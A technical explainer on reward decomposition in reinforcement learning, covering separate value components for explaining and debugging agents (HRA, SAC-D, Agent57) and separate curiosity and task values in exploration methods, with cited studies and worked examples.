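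HRA's bars explain the agent's choice, since the agent chooses by adding up these numbers. But they are a bad forecast, because the agent never collects the gold. Sarsa has a milder version of this problem, because its values describe the agent as it behaved during training, including its random moves, and designers usually switch exploration off afterwards.

### Do reward bars help people understand an agent?

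Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people with no background in AI. The participants followed an agent through 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. At each decision, the agent had to choose one of several objects to attack. Its critic had six components, one for damaging and one for destroying each of three kinds of object (enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities).

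One group saw only the game. A second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect a network's output. A third also saw reward bars, and a fourth saw both. Participants predicted each attack before they saw the agent's choice and the explanation for it. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions with a rubric.

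Participants who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than those who saw neither (p = 0.005). Those who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, also scored higher than those who didn't (p = 0.012), while the same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086). But the reward-bar result includes the people who saw both, and Anderson and colleagues concluded that only the combination significantly improved scores over the control group.

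Reward bars did help participants find a fault in the agent. It had learnt with decomposed Sarsa, and its random moves in training had sometimes hit friendly forts. After training it seemed never to attack a friend if it had another option, yet its bars still showed large expected penalties for damaging friends, even when it attacked enemies. Eight participants noticed this "paranoia", and all eight had seen the reward bars.

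The explanations were less useful for predicting the agent's next attack. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved with practice. On one decision, everyone who had seen only reward bars guessed wrong, apparently because the choice depended on the agent's own health, which the saliency maps highlighted. On three others, the group with both explanations did worst and the control group did best. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. The game was deliberately simple, so a realistic one could well overload people more.

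Two later online studies tested only whether people can work out an agent's preferences. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities, such as driving fast or keeping to the right-hand lane. After screening, the highway driving study had 127 participants and the Ms. Pac-Man study had 159. Participants judged which of two reward components each agent favored, or whether it favored neither.

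Some participants saw still images with reward bars, and others saw short videos without them. The researchers chose the scenes either at random from the agent's runs or with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks states where the Q-value differs greatly between actions.

Reward bars improved accuracy in both studies, with p-values between 0.014 and 0.018 for driving and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man. Without bars, HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man. Adding it to the bars did not significantly improve overall accuracy in either study, though it may help people judge preferences that are close. One driving agent received 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The success rate for judging its preferences was 55% with bars and HIGHLIGHTS, 44% with bars and random scenes, 26% with HIGHLIGHTS alone and 18% with neither, but the confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap. In the driving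 study, the people who did better with reward bars were no more confident in their answers.

Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have favored reward bars too much. The bars display almost exactly what participants had to rank. Their agents also used HRA's separate updates, so the bars could show an agent's priorities without reliably predicting the rewards it would collect. Together with the results from the strategy game, this is fair evidence that bars help people see what an agent is trading off, but little evidence that they help people predict what it will do next.

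### Adding separate values to an existing actor-critic

Most of these agents choose from a short list of actions, whereas a robot may have to set the force at each joint. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) adapt actor-critic methods for such tasks. Their intended user is the designer, who needs to find out why training has gone wrong. The recipe has three steps:

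1. Give the Q-network one output per reward component instead of a single output.
2. Train each output with the algorithm's usual update, using that component's reward in place of the total.
3. Add up the weighted outputs to recover the composite value, and use it to improve the policy as usual.

Every output is computed using the policy's own next action, so correct component values add up exactly to the total value. MacGlashan and colleagues applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method that adds a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random. They call the result SAC-D and treat the bonus as one more component. But following the recipe literally produced worse policies than ordinary SAC, and they traced this to two problems.

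The first concerns SAC's protection against overestimates. A policy trained to choose high-valued actions also favours actions whose values are overestimated, so SAC trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate. Suppose one network predicts 10 for progress and −4 for energy, a total of 6, and the other predicts 7 and −2, a total of 5. Taking the lower estimate for each component gives 7 and −4, a total of 3, which is lower than either network's total. Summing separate minima makes the total too low, just as HRA's summing of separate maxima makes it too high. SAC-D instead uses all the component values from the network with the lower composite value, here 7 and −2. Overestimates matter most in the composite value because that is what the policy maximises.

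The second problem is conflict between the outputs. They share most of a network, so a change that reduces the error in one component can increase it in another. MacGlashan and colleagues address this with Conflict-Averse Gradient descent (CAGrad). The gradient is the direction in which a change to the network reduces an error fastest. At each update, CAGrad solves a small optimisation problem to weight each component's gradient, aiming to help the component that would otherwise improve least. In practice, it gave less weight to components with very large errors, which kept them from dominating the update.

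The researchers compared the versions on eight simulated control tasks, with ten runs of each: a lunar lander, a two-legged walker on easy and hard ground, and five other walking or running bodies. They kept SAC's published settings. The naive version did significantly worse than SAC overall. With both corrections, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC, though its scores varied more. It was clearly better on the walker's hard course, but the researchers make no strong claim about when to expect such a gain.

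With only the twin-network correction, SAC-D roughly matched SAC on most tasks but did much worse on the four-legged Ant task. Ant episodes seldom end early, so the stored experience contains few examples of early endings. When an episode does end early, all future progress and control costs vanish at once, and every component value is badly wrong. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that SAC suffers less because progress and control costs partly cancel in the total. Removing the early endings brought the two methods' performance much closer. If that explanation is right, merging the components hides information from an observer but also makes the value easier to learn.

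Learning separate values also slows training. On the walker's hard course, SAC made 174 training updates per second, SAC-D made 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad made 26. At those speeds, a million updates take about 1.6, 2 and 11 hours, respectively. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a faster solver for CAGrad's inner problem might narrow the gap.

### A large component value may not affect the choice

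Suppose a walking agent chooses its effort a between 0 and 1. Staying upright adds 100 to the value at any effort, progress adds 6a − 4a², and energy use adds −2a. The composite value is 100 + 4a − 4a², which is highest at a = 0.5.

| Component | Value at a = 0.5 | Change in the best effort if the component is removed | Slope at a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying upright | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Progress | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
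| Energy | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Staying upright makes up almost all of the composite value, but removing it wouldn't change the agent's choice, because the agent receives the 100 for staying upright at every level of effort. A bar chart of the component values for the chosen action would make staying upright look like the main reason for the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure each component's influence separately from its value.

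Ideally, influence would be the distance between the action of the best policy and the action of the best policy for a reward without that component. That would require training another agent for every component. A cheaper version keeps the current component values and compares the best actions with and without the component, as in the table's third column. SAC doesn't search for the best action directly, however. It improves the policy in small steps along the slope of the composite value, so the measure that the researchers use compares slopes:

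Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the composite value without component i, ∇ₐ is the slope with respect to the action, and λ is the step size. The two composite values differ only by wᵢQᵢ, so the component's influence is how steeply wᵢQᵢ changes around the chosen action, and a component whose value is large but flat there has none.

At the best action the slopes must cancel out, so progress and energy have equal influence in the example. But the third column shows that removing progress changes the effort twice as much as removing energy does. The formula measures how strongly each component pulls on the current action, not how far the action would move without that component.

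A designer can divide each influence by the total and follow the resulting shares through an episode. In one run on the hard course, forward progress had the most influence on the walker's decisions except at two points, where the penalty for falling had more. The first was at the edge of a pit. At the second, the walker could no longer move forward and stood still rather than risk a fall.

### Faults that the total would have hidden

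Both groups studied Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land gently on a pad. Its reward includes a landing bonus, a crash penalty and shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning, for example by rewarding low speed or closeness to the pad. Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the shaping rewards governed nearly all of their agents' decisions, even near the ground, where they had expected the crash penalty to matter most. In MacGlashan and colleagues' version, which had continuous actions, the shaping rewards for position, angle and speed also kept a large share of the influence across ten runs. The two groups used different algorithms and measures, so the pattern is less likely to be specific to one agent. A designer who cares about safe landings would want to know that the agent is mostly following the shaping rewards.

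Juozapaitis and colleagues found huge positive values in HRA for components that could only be penalties, an error nobody could have seen in a single total. They traced it to Adam, the method that adjusted the network's weights. Early in training, Adam could produce small positive values, which bootstrapping then fed into later targets and amplified.

MacGlashan and colleagues saw predictions for the crash penalty drift above zero in SAC-D, most clearly when they cut the store of past experience to 20,000 steps. They capped the training target at zero:

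y = min(0, r + γQ(s′, a′))

They also penalised positive predictions directly. The predictions then stayed negative and were easier to interpret, but the agent did not land any better.

Another fault was in the agent's observations. Near the end of an episode, the prediction for the landing bonus went flat when it should have risen. The simulator gives the bonus many steps after touchdown, and nothing in the observations changed in between, so the critic couldn't predict how soon the bonus would come. The researchers trained a new value network with one extra input, the time since the craft stopped moving. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the root-mean-square error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between prediction and actual return rose from 0.52 to nearly 1.

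On the walker's hard course, the penalty for falling dominated early training, while the predicted value of forward progress stayed near zero. An untrained walker falls far more often than it advances, so it can learn to stand still. MacGlashan and colleagues started the weight on the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it towards 1 during training. The walkers then moved forward much more in early training. The weight was easy to change because the agent applies the weights only when it adds up the component values.

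SAC-D eventually learns good policies for both tasks without any of these fixes, which MacGlashan and colleagues present as examples of a way of working. They argue that working this way saves trial and error, but they did not compare designers who had the separate values with designers who didn't.

### What the designer must supply

The method needs a reward that comes in components, and many robotics tasks have only a signal for success or failure. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) create components from visible properties. For a robot arm that must pick up cubes in a set order of colours, one component is for colour and another is for shape. Their critic estimates a value for each component at every point in the camera image where the arm could grasp. In one scene, the arm chose a blue cube, with values of 0.557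 for colour and 0.516 for shape, over a red cube with 0.017 and 0.745. The blue cube's value was 0.540 higher for colour and 0.229 lower for shape, so the arm chose it because of its colour.

Lu and colleagues also chose the actions with explanation in mind. If several objects lie to the left of the gripper, the bars for "move left" don't show which object the arm is moving toward. An action such as "grasp here" identifies the object, but it requires the designer to supply a grasping routine as well as the reward components.

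MacGlashan and colleagues studied only rewards that are weighted sums of components. This form is fairly flexible because each component can be a complicated function of the state. However, it excludes a reward that multiplies service quality by safety, for instance, unless the designer treats the product as a single component.

The component values also describe only the policy that the agent has learnt. If the designer of the maze makes energy five times as important, the stored values at S, 8.1 for treasure and −2.71 for energy, give a total of 8.1 − 5 × 2.71 = −5.45. That is the value of continuing to go right, but an agent retrained with the new weight would go left for the coin, which is worth 2 − 5 = −3. The stored values can evaluate the current policy under new weights, but the designer has to retrain the agent to find out what it would do after retraining.

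The separate values are the agent's estimates, and MacGlashan and colleagues warn against treating them as the truth. A chart that accurately shows a critic's wrong estimates is useful for debugging, as with the landing bonus, but it could do harm if an operator read it as a forecast.

### When does the agent expect each reward?

A component value still combines rewards that arrive at different times. The critic that Towers and colleagues propose has a separate output for the reward at each of the next N steps, and one more for the remainder, which covers all later rewards. The first output learns from the reward the agent has just received. Each later output learns from the previous output at the next state, multiplied by the discount, and the last also includes the next state's remainder. At K in the maze, the first output is −1, the energy for the next step. The second is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1,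 from the step into the treasure room. They add up to the same 7.1 as before.

Towers and colleagues converted agents that already played Atari games well. In three games the converted agents scored about as well as the originals, but they ran roughly 10% fewer training steps per second. This doesn't show that such a critic would learn equally well from scratch.

With 40 future steps, the predicted rewards for the shooting game Space Invaders peaked every eight or nine steps, which fits the pace at which the player can fire. In Seaquest, another shooting game, the predicted reward came sooner if the agent fired now than if it did nothing, but it was similar in size, and the predictions after that were the same. The agent would probably fire soon anyway, so the choice made little difference in the long run. A critic split only by reward source would have shown a small gap in the value of hits,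 but not that a short delay caused it.

Towers and colleagues suggested combining the two splits, and *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) does so. Its method learns the expected total of a reward or event over the next step, the next two steps, and so on. Subtracting each total from the one after it, and undoing the discount, gives the expected amount at a particular step. The method can learn from exploratory data and also covers actions the policy wouldn't choose, which is necessary for comparing two actions.

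One test used a simulated taxi that has to pick up and deliver a passenger before its fuel runs out, with a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic on each move. With 10 units of fuel, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger after four or five steps and finish the delivery after nine or ten. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger only from about step 18. With 10 units, the predictions also included a possible large penalty around step 10, because a few traffic delays could leave the taxi stranded. One suggested response is for the designer to adjust the penalty for running out of fuel.

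Such detail requires many more predictions. Eight reward components over 40 steps would need 320 outputs per action, and each one can be wrong. Ruggeri and colleagues compared their predicted probabilities with exact ones over the states from 10,000 episodes. The mean squared error was below 0.001 for every type of event, and they concluded that the explanations were reliable. But some individual errors were large. For actions that the policy did not choose, the worst error in the probability of a delivery averaged 0.44 across ten runs, and the worst error for an ordinary move averaged 0.78. Someone who asks why the taxi didn't take a particular turning could therefore, in rare cases, get a badly wrong answer.

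## Why do curious agents keep separate values for curiosity and for the task?

An agent can generate part of its own reward, in addition to the rewards a designer specifies, such as treasure, energy and crash penalties. This helps in games such as Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari platform game in which even a perfect player needs hundreds of steps to get from one reward to the next. An agent that moves at random seldom finds a reward to learn from, so researchers add a novelty bonus for reaching states unlike those it has already seen. This self-generated bonus is called an intrinsic reward, and the points that the game supplies are called extrinsic rewards.

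The simplest bonus is 1/√n for entering a state for the nth time. Suppose the agent in the key-and-door maze receives this bonus. On the first trip to the right, each of the three steps earns a bonus of 1, so the discounted bonus from S is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. On the hundredth trip, each step earns 0.1, and the discounted bonus from S is 0.271. Treasure and energy are worth 5.39 on both trips. A critic with a single value must therefore track a total that falls from 8.1 to 5.66, even though the maze hasn't changed.

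A novelty bonus has no natural scale. Its size differs between games and drifts during training, so it can far outweigh the points in one game and have little effect in another. It may also need a different discount from the task reward, and its return should arguably continue past the end of an episode.

### How Random Network Distillation produces a bonus

Counting visits works only if states recur, and an agent that sees the game as screen images almost never meets exactly the same image twice. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replace the count with a prediction error:

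1. Give a neural network f random weights and never train it. It turns each screen into a list of numbers that mean nothing in particular.
2. Train a second network, f̂, to output the same numbers for the screens the agent visits.
3. When the agent reaches a new state s′, pay it the squared gap between the two outputs, i = ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The gap between f̂ and f is small for screens like those f̂ has trained on and larger for unfamiliar ones. A good enough training method could find an f̂ that copies f everywhere, which would leave no bonus for new states. Burda and colleagues tested this by training f̂ on images of handwritten zeros mixed with images of one other digit. The error on new images of the other digit fell as its share of the training set rose, so the error still reflected novelty under ordinary training.

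Earlier bonuses had the agent predict the next screen, which attracts agents to anything unpredictable, such as a television showing static. Predicting the output of the random network f avoids this problem because the output depends only on the screen in front of the agent, not on chance.

Burda and colleagues compared Random Network Distillation with an agent that predicted what came next, changing what f̂ had to predict and keeping the rest of the agent, including its separate curiosity value. In Montezuma's Revenge, Random Network Distillation averaged 8,152 points and the other agent averaged 400. The lower-scoring agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the game sometimes repeated the previous action at random and the agent could never predict whether one more step would take it across the boundary. You can't detect this fault from the separate curiosity value,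 because it could be high and perfectly accurate whether the bonus came from randomness or from new places.

To keep the bonus on a steady scale, the researchers divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the intrinsic returns.

### Why the two rewards need two heads

Burda and colleagues argue that the curiosity return should continue after a game ends. Suppose a player tries a risky jump towards what may be a secret room. A player who fails loses only the time spent replaying the dull opening. But if the curiosity return ended with the game, failure would count as losing all future discoveries, and an agent that learnt from such returns would become too cautious. The return from points should end with each game, because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and repeat the cycle forever.

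A single value head can't bootstrap correctly when the return for points ends at death but the return for curiosity continues past it. Suppose the opening room is worth 5 in future points and 3 in future curiosity reward, and a fatal jump sends the agent back there. The update for points should count nothing after the death, while the update for curiosity should count the 3, discounted. A single head stores only the sum, 8, from which the 3 can't be recovered. The same problem arises if the two rewards have different discounts.

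The agent therefore has two value heads, each with its own temporal-difference error:

δ_E = e + γ_E V_E(s′) − V_E(s), with V_E(s′) set to 0 at game over

δ_I = i + γ_I V_I(s′) − V_I(s)

Here e is the extrinsic reward and i the intrinsic one. Burda and colleagues train the agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. PPO combines these errors over many steps into an advantage, an estimate of how much better an action turned out than the critic expected. There is one advantage for each reward, and the policy learns from their weighted sum. With the default weights, that is

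A = 2A_E + A_I

If an action has an advantage of −0.5 for points and +1.2 for curiosity, the sum is 0.7, and the policy becomes slightly more likely to repeat the action. The critic keeps the two reward sources separate, but the actor receives a single number, as it would from an ordinary critic.

### Does the second head improve performance?

A second head allows different endings and discounts, and it might also help the critic learn. Burda and colleagues expected this because two heads give the network an extra training signal and keep the fixed task reward separate from the changing curiosity bonus. Ramezani Dooraki and Iosifidis (2023) make a similar argument in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning based Low-Level Flight Control* for a quadcopter that learns to set its own motor speeds. They add that a designer can give each value its own learning rate.

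Separate value heads gave no benefit in a direct test on Montezuma's Revenge. Burda and colleagues set both discounts to 0.99 and stopped both returns at game over, so that one head could estimate the combined return. One head did slightly better than two. When the curiosity return continued past game over, which requires two heads, the agent found more rooms but scored about the same on average. This change had increased exploration more when curiosity was the only reward. The researchers suggest that the game's points help the agent retain useful behaviour.

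Using different discounts for the two values mattered more. Raising the task discount from 0.99 to 0.999, while keeping the curiosity discount at 0.99, greatly improved the score. This makes sense when rewards are far apart, since a reward 300 steps away keeps 5% of its value at 0.99 and 74% at 0.999. Raising the curiosity discount to 0.999 as well made the results worse, although the higher discount had done no harm in the tests with curiosity alone, where one run found 21 rooms.

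This is the paper's best evidence for a second value head, but it is less reliable than it looks. When the researchers later ran ten new seeds of the best setting, the results differed greatly from the earlier ones. They think scores in this game depend heavily on a few discrete choices, such as whether the agent goes left or right from the first room, and that an older version of their code may also have contributed to the difference.

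The final scores also don't show how much the second value head contributes, because the complete agent adds both that head and the bonus to PPO. It scored 8,152 points, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human. Both agents had a task discount of 0.999, so the discount doesn't explain the gap between them.

An extra head can also change what the rest of the network learns. In *When Should Agents Explore?*, Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) built an agent that switches between collecting points and seeking novelty, with a head for each. Agents with the novelty head performed differently from agents without it, even when they never entered the novelty-seeking mode. Pîslar and colleagues attribute the difference to the head acting as an auxiliary task, an extra prediction that shapes the layers both heads share, so they warn against comparing the two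 kinds of agent directly.

### From Never Give Up to Agent57

Once the bonus from Random Network Distillation has faded, the agent has little reason to revisit a familiar place that might still lead somewhere new. *Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a bonus that lasts. The agent keeps a memory of the current episode and clears it before the next. The bonus is roughly 1/√n, where n estimates how often the agent has been in a similar state during the episode, multiplied by a factor between 1 and 5 based on the Random Network Distillation error. That factor falls to 1 over training, but the 1/√n term starts afresh each episode.

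A permanent curiosity bonus would keep distracting the agent from the task, so the agent learns a family of policies. Each policy maximises a mixed reward e + βi, where e is the reward from points, i is the curiosity reward, and β takes one of 32 values from 0 to 0.3. The policy with β = 0 maximises points alone. One network estimates the values for all the policies, taking β as an input. The discount factor ranges from 0.997 for β = 0 to 0.99 for the most curious policy, because curiosity rewards arrive often and vary little, while points may be far in the future.

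This network outputs one combined value for each β, rather than separate values for curiosity and the task. Subtracting the value at β = 0 from the value at β = 0.3 doesn't isolate the curiosity part, because the two values assume different policies and discounts.

Learning the full family of policies helped in some games. In Pong, an agent with a single curious policy scored −9.4, while the β = 0 policy from the full family scored 19.6. But in Breakout, the full agent scored only 533, while R2D2, the agent it was built on, scored 838 without a curiosity bonus. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspected that learning about curiosity was interfering with learning about points, and suggested having the policies share less of the network. They also say that in Surround and Ice Hockey, the best way to explore is almost the opposite of the best way to play.

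Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, then separated the two rewards. Their agent has one network for each reward and adds the outputs:

Q(s, a, β) = Q_E(s, a, β) + βQ_I(s, a, β)

Both networks learn from the same stored experience, each with its own reward. Their updates use the same next action, the one with the highest weighted sum of the two values, which is the joint rule from Q-decomposition. The weighted sum of the two updates is therefore an ordinary update on the total reward, e + βi. Each round of updates multiplies the largest error in the sum by at most γ, so the sum converges to the optimal value for that reward.

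The proof requires exact updates, the same discount for both rewards, and a fixed intrinsic reward. In practice the intrinsic reward isn't fixed, because it depends on what the agent has seen in the episode and on how far training has gone. Still, the result shows that separating the networks doesn't change what the agent is trying to learn.

Agent57 again uses 32 values of β from 0 to 0.3, many of them close to 0 or 0.3. It pairs them with discounts that fall from 0.9999 for β = 0 to 0.99 for β = 0.3, the most curious policy. Before each episode, a controller picks one pair, favouring those that have recently scored well.

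### What separate networks changed

One test of the separation used a room of 15 × 15 cells with one coin. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the episode. The best policy for points goes straight to the coin, while the most curious policy avoids it and visits every other cell. With a single network, the β = 0 policy got worse at collecting the coin as the largest β in the family increased. Separate networks made that policy much more robust to this change. The conflict depends on the coin ending the episode, because otherwise both policies could start by collecting it.

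Surround has the same structure, since catching the opponent sends the player back to the start. Random play scores −10 and perfect play scores 10. Never Give Up did about as well as random play, but with separate networks it scored 9.77. On ten difficult games, removing the separation from Agent57 cut its performance by more than 20%. The full agent beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games, up from 51 for Never Give Up, though the controller and training on longer stretches of experience also contributed.

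These results are compatible with the ablation by Burda and colleagues. Their agent used one fixed mixture of rewards and two heads on a shared network, whereas Agent57 represents 32 mixtures, some of which require opposite behaviour, and uses two complete networks. Two networks also have more capacity than a single network of the same design, so part of the gain may come from size. The coin test makes interference the more likely explanation, because the single network got worse as the curiosity values grew. Separate values seem to help when the two rewards differ greatly in scale and favour different behaviour, but there is little evidence that they help otherwise.

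### A split for learning can be a poor record

| Agent | What it stores | Future behaviour behind each value |
|---|---|---|
| Random Network Distillation | One task value and one curiosity value | The current policy, which pursues both |
| Never Give Up | One composite value for each β | The best policy for that mixture |
| Agent57 | A task value and a curiosity value for each β | The best policy for that mixture |
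| Pîslar and colleagues | One task value and one curiosity value | The best policy for that reward alone |

The task value in Random Network Distillation estimates the points the agent will collect while it also seeks novelty. Burda and colleagues used this estimate to judge when their agent had collected all the points it could reliably get. They noticed that the agent often began to take risks after that, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and so rare in the agent's experience.

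The curiosity value is harder to interpret. The bonus shrinks while the head is still learning to predict it, and the running rescaling changes its unit, so a value of 3 early in training isn't comparable to a 3 later on. The value also includes the bonuses expected from discoveries in later games, after the agent has died in this one.

To interpret a task value in Agent57, an observer also has to know β, the weight on the curiosity reward. In the room with the coin, the correct task value of a step towards a nearby coin is close to 1 for the policy with β = 0. For the most curious policy it is close to 0, even though the task reward is the same, because that policy will turn away before reaching the coin. In the agent built by Pîslar and colleagues, each head estimates how much of its own reward the agent would collect by pursuing that reward from then on. The agent keeps switching between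 the two rewards, so neither value predicts what the agent will actually collect.

Agent57 also shows that the accuracy of the separate values may matter little for performance. Its networks learn returns on a compressed scale, roughly √(x + 1) − 1 for a positive return x, because large numbers are hard for a network to fit. On that scale, a task return of 99 becomes 9 and a curiosity return of 3 becomes 1. With a curiosity weight of 1, the agent adds these to get 10, but compressing the combined return of 102 gives about 9.15. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also derived a version that undoes the compression before adding, and proved that it converges to the correct compressed total. It performed no better, so they kept the plain sum. They conjecture that the agent then maximises some non-linear mixture of the two rewards. This is good enough for playing Atari, but reading the two outputs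 as shares of the expected return would give the wrong proportions.

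## Does switching off the curiosity value show which exploration habits remain?

An agent that learnt with a novelty bonus may keep exploring long after exploration has stopped helping with the task. If its critic has separate values for curiosity and for the task, one way to check is to remove the curiosity value after training and watch what the agent still does. Whether this works depends on how the agent picks its actions.

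In Random Network Distillation, a policy network picks the actions. The two value heads only help train that network, so deleting the curiosity head after training doesn't change what the agent does. The agent that Burda and colleagues saw jumping back and forth over a moving skull would keep jumping, but this wouldn't show that the jumps help it score. The task head can't pick actions instead, because it estimates the value of a state, not of each action. The same is true of *Adventurer* (2025), which also trains one policy on the weighted sum of two advantages.

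Agent57 has no policy network and picks the action with the highest Q_E + βQ_I, so setting β to zero in this sum can change its behaviour at once. But β is also an input to both networks, specifying which policy in the family to evaluate. If only the weight in the sum changes, the agent acts on the task values it learnt for a curious policy. If the input changes too, the agent runs a different policy, with values learnt for β = 0. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues compared the β = 0 policy with the most curious one in the room with the coin, which differs from removing the curiosity term from a curious policy. The two policies in Agent57 also have different discount factors, so a difference between them may come from the discount as well as from curiosity.

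Never Give Up has no separate curiosity term to remove, and Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues say that its exploratory behaviour "cannot be easily turned off".

### Why the remaining task value can mislead

Suppose a curious agent has a discount of 0.9 and a β of 1. In state s, action b ends the episode with a task reward of 3. Action a gives no reward and leads to state m. In state m, the agent can enter a novelty room, which gives an intrinsic reward of 6 and no task reward, or take an exit, which gives a task reward of 5. Either choice ends the episode.

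At m, the room beats the exit by 6 to 5, so the curious agent enters the room. Its values at s are therefore:

| Action at s | Task value | Curiosity value | Composite value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 | 5.4 |
| b | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The agent takes action a, enters the room and earns no task reward. With the curiosity value switched off, it compares a task value of 0 for a with 3 for b, so it takes b and earns 3. But taking a and then the exit is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5.

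If the agent reached m, it would take the exit, since its task values there are 5 for the exit and 0 for the room. It doesn't go to m because the task value of a is still the value of taking a and then entering the room. As in Q-decomposition, each component value is for the policy that maximizes the sum. The best first move for the task is a, but an observer who saw the agent give it up might conclude that only curiosity had made it worth taking.

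The test can also fail in the other direction, by making a choice that depends on curiosity look independent of it. Suppose b brings an intrinsic reward of 3 as well as its task reward. Its composite value is then 6, so the curious agent takes b. With curiosity switched off, b still has the higher value, 3 to 0, so the agent's choice doesn't change. But an agent that had learned to maximize the task reward alone would go to m and take the exit.

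If the task values are exact for the curious policy, an agent that always picks the action with the highest task value earns at least as much task reward, on average, as the curious policy did. Any gain is therefore a lower bound on the task reward lost to curiosity. Here the gain is 3 and the full loss is 4.5. This guarantee may fail when a network estimates the task values, because a curious agent rarely takes some actions and has little experience from which to learn their values.

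None of the researchers cited here removed the curiosity value from a trained agent to measure its exploration habits. Their experiments are more like the other probes in this table.

| Probe | Result in the example | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the curiosity value | b, worth 3 | The weight on curiosity in each choice, with the old task values |
| Recalculate the task values for the resulting policy | a, then the exit, worth 4.5 | The error from outdated assumptions about later behaviour |
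| Train a new policy on the same experience, with task reward only | a, then the exit, if the experience covers both | The effect of the bonus on what the agent learns from given experience |
| Train the same agent further without the bonus | Depends on what it tries or has stored | How long the habits last |
| Train another agent that never has a bonus | Depends on whether it finds the exit | The whole effect of the bonus, including what it led the agent to discover |

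Recalculation works in the example because the agent without its curiosity value would take the exit at m. Under that policy, the task value of a is 4.5, so the agent then prefers a to b. If the values are in a table, recalculating them and choosing actions again until nothing changes produces the best policy for the task.

Further training is harder to interpret because the agent loses old habits while learning new ones. A Q-learning agent with stored experience can correct the value of *a* without going back to *m*. An agent that learns only from new steps has to try *a* again, and it may rarely do so while *b* looks better.

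### Does the bonus fade by itself?

A bonus of 1/√n never reaches zero, however many visits the agent makes. If the bonus soon did reach zero and the agent kept learning, its exploration habits might fade without any intervention. Whitney, Bloesch and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Exploration and Exploitation Policies for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, gave agents 20 episodes of a skilled policy's experience in a 40 × 40 grid with one goal. An agent without a bonus quickly learnt the best route, while an agent with a bonus kept exploring even though its data already contained enough information to find the goal.

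*Offline Retraining for Online RL* (Mark, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tracked the Random Network Distillation bonus in two simulated robot tasks. The bonus didn't approach zero in either task, and it rose during training in a maze with a four-legged robot.

An agent can keep earning intrinsic reward without learning anything about the world. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes agents that keep a random display active because they continue to earn this reward from randomness they already know about. Switching off such an agent's curiosity value would remove a preference for randomness rather than a habit of exploring.

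A bonus can persist without changing which policy is best if it has the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ assigns each state a score, because the scores of intermediate states cancel along any trajectory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that two current novelty bonuses, E3B and NovelD, don't have this form and so may change the best policy. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a similar warning about persistent intrinsic rewards in general.

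### Separate policies for exploration and for the task

DEEP, Whitney and colleagues' remedy, learns two policies from the same stored experience. The task policy maximises the task reward, and the exploration policy maximises only the bonus. During training, the agent draws 64 candidate actions from the task policy and picks one at random, favouring those that the exploration policy scores highly. For evaluation, it uses the task policy alone. The task policy's values describe an agent that will keep pursuing the task, so in the example the value of a would correctly be 4.5.

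The tests covered four standard control tasks and four versions that were harder to explore. Adding a bonus to soft actor-critic (SAC) made it significantly worse on two of the standard tasks. The bonus helped on two of the harder versions and hurt on the other two. DEEP did about as well as plain SAC or better on all eight tasks.

One more comparison separates the effect of a second value function from that of a second policy. Whitney and colleagues gave SAC one Q-function for the task and another for the bonus, but trained a single policy to maximise their sum. This agent did worse than one with a single Q-function for the mixed reward, so splitting the value alone did not remove the bias. But the second policy probably doesn't account for all of DEEP's advantage, because DEEP also recalculates old bonuses from current visit counts and updates its exploration policy unusually fast.

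Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, let the exploration policy pursue the task reward as well as the bonus. A separate exploitation policy learns from the same experience using the task reward alone. The researchers tested this in two environments:

- In DeepSea, the agent must move right at every step, at a small cost each time, to reach a goal worth 1.
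- In Hallway, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and 1 more for every 10 steps it stays there, so exploring further costs it reward.

The table gives scores averaged over all of training for three versions of the same actor-critic method. The versions in the last two columns use a count-based bonus.

| Task | Never had a bonus | Trained with the bonus | Separate exploitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
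| DeepSea, 14 steps | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
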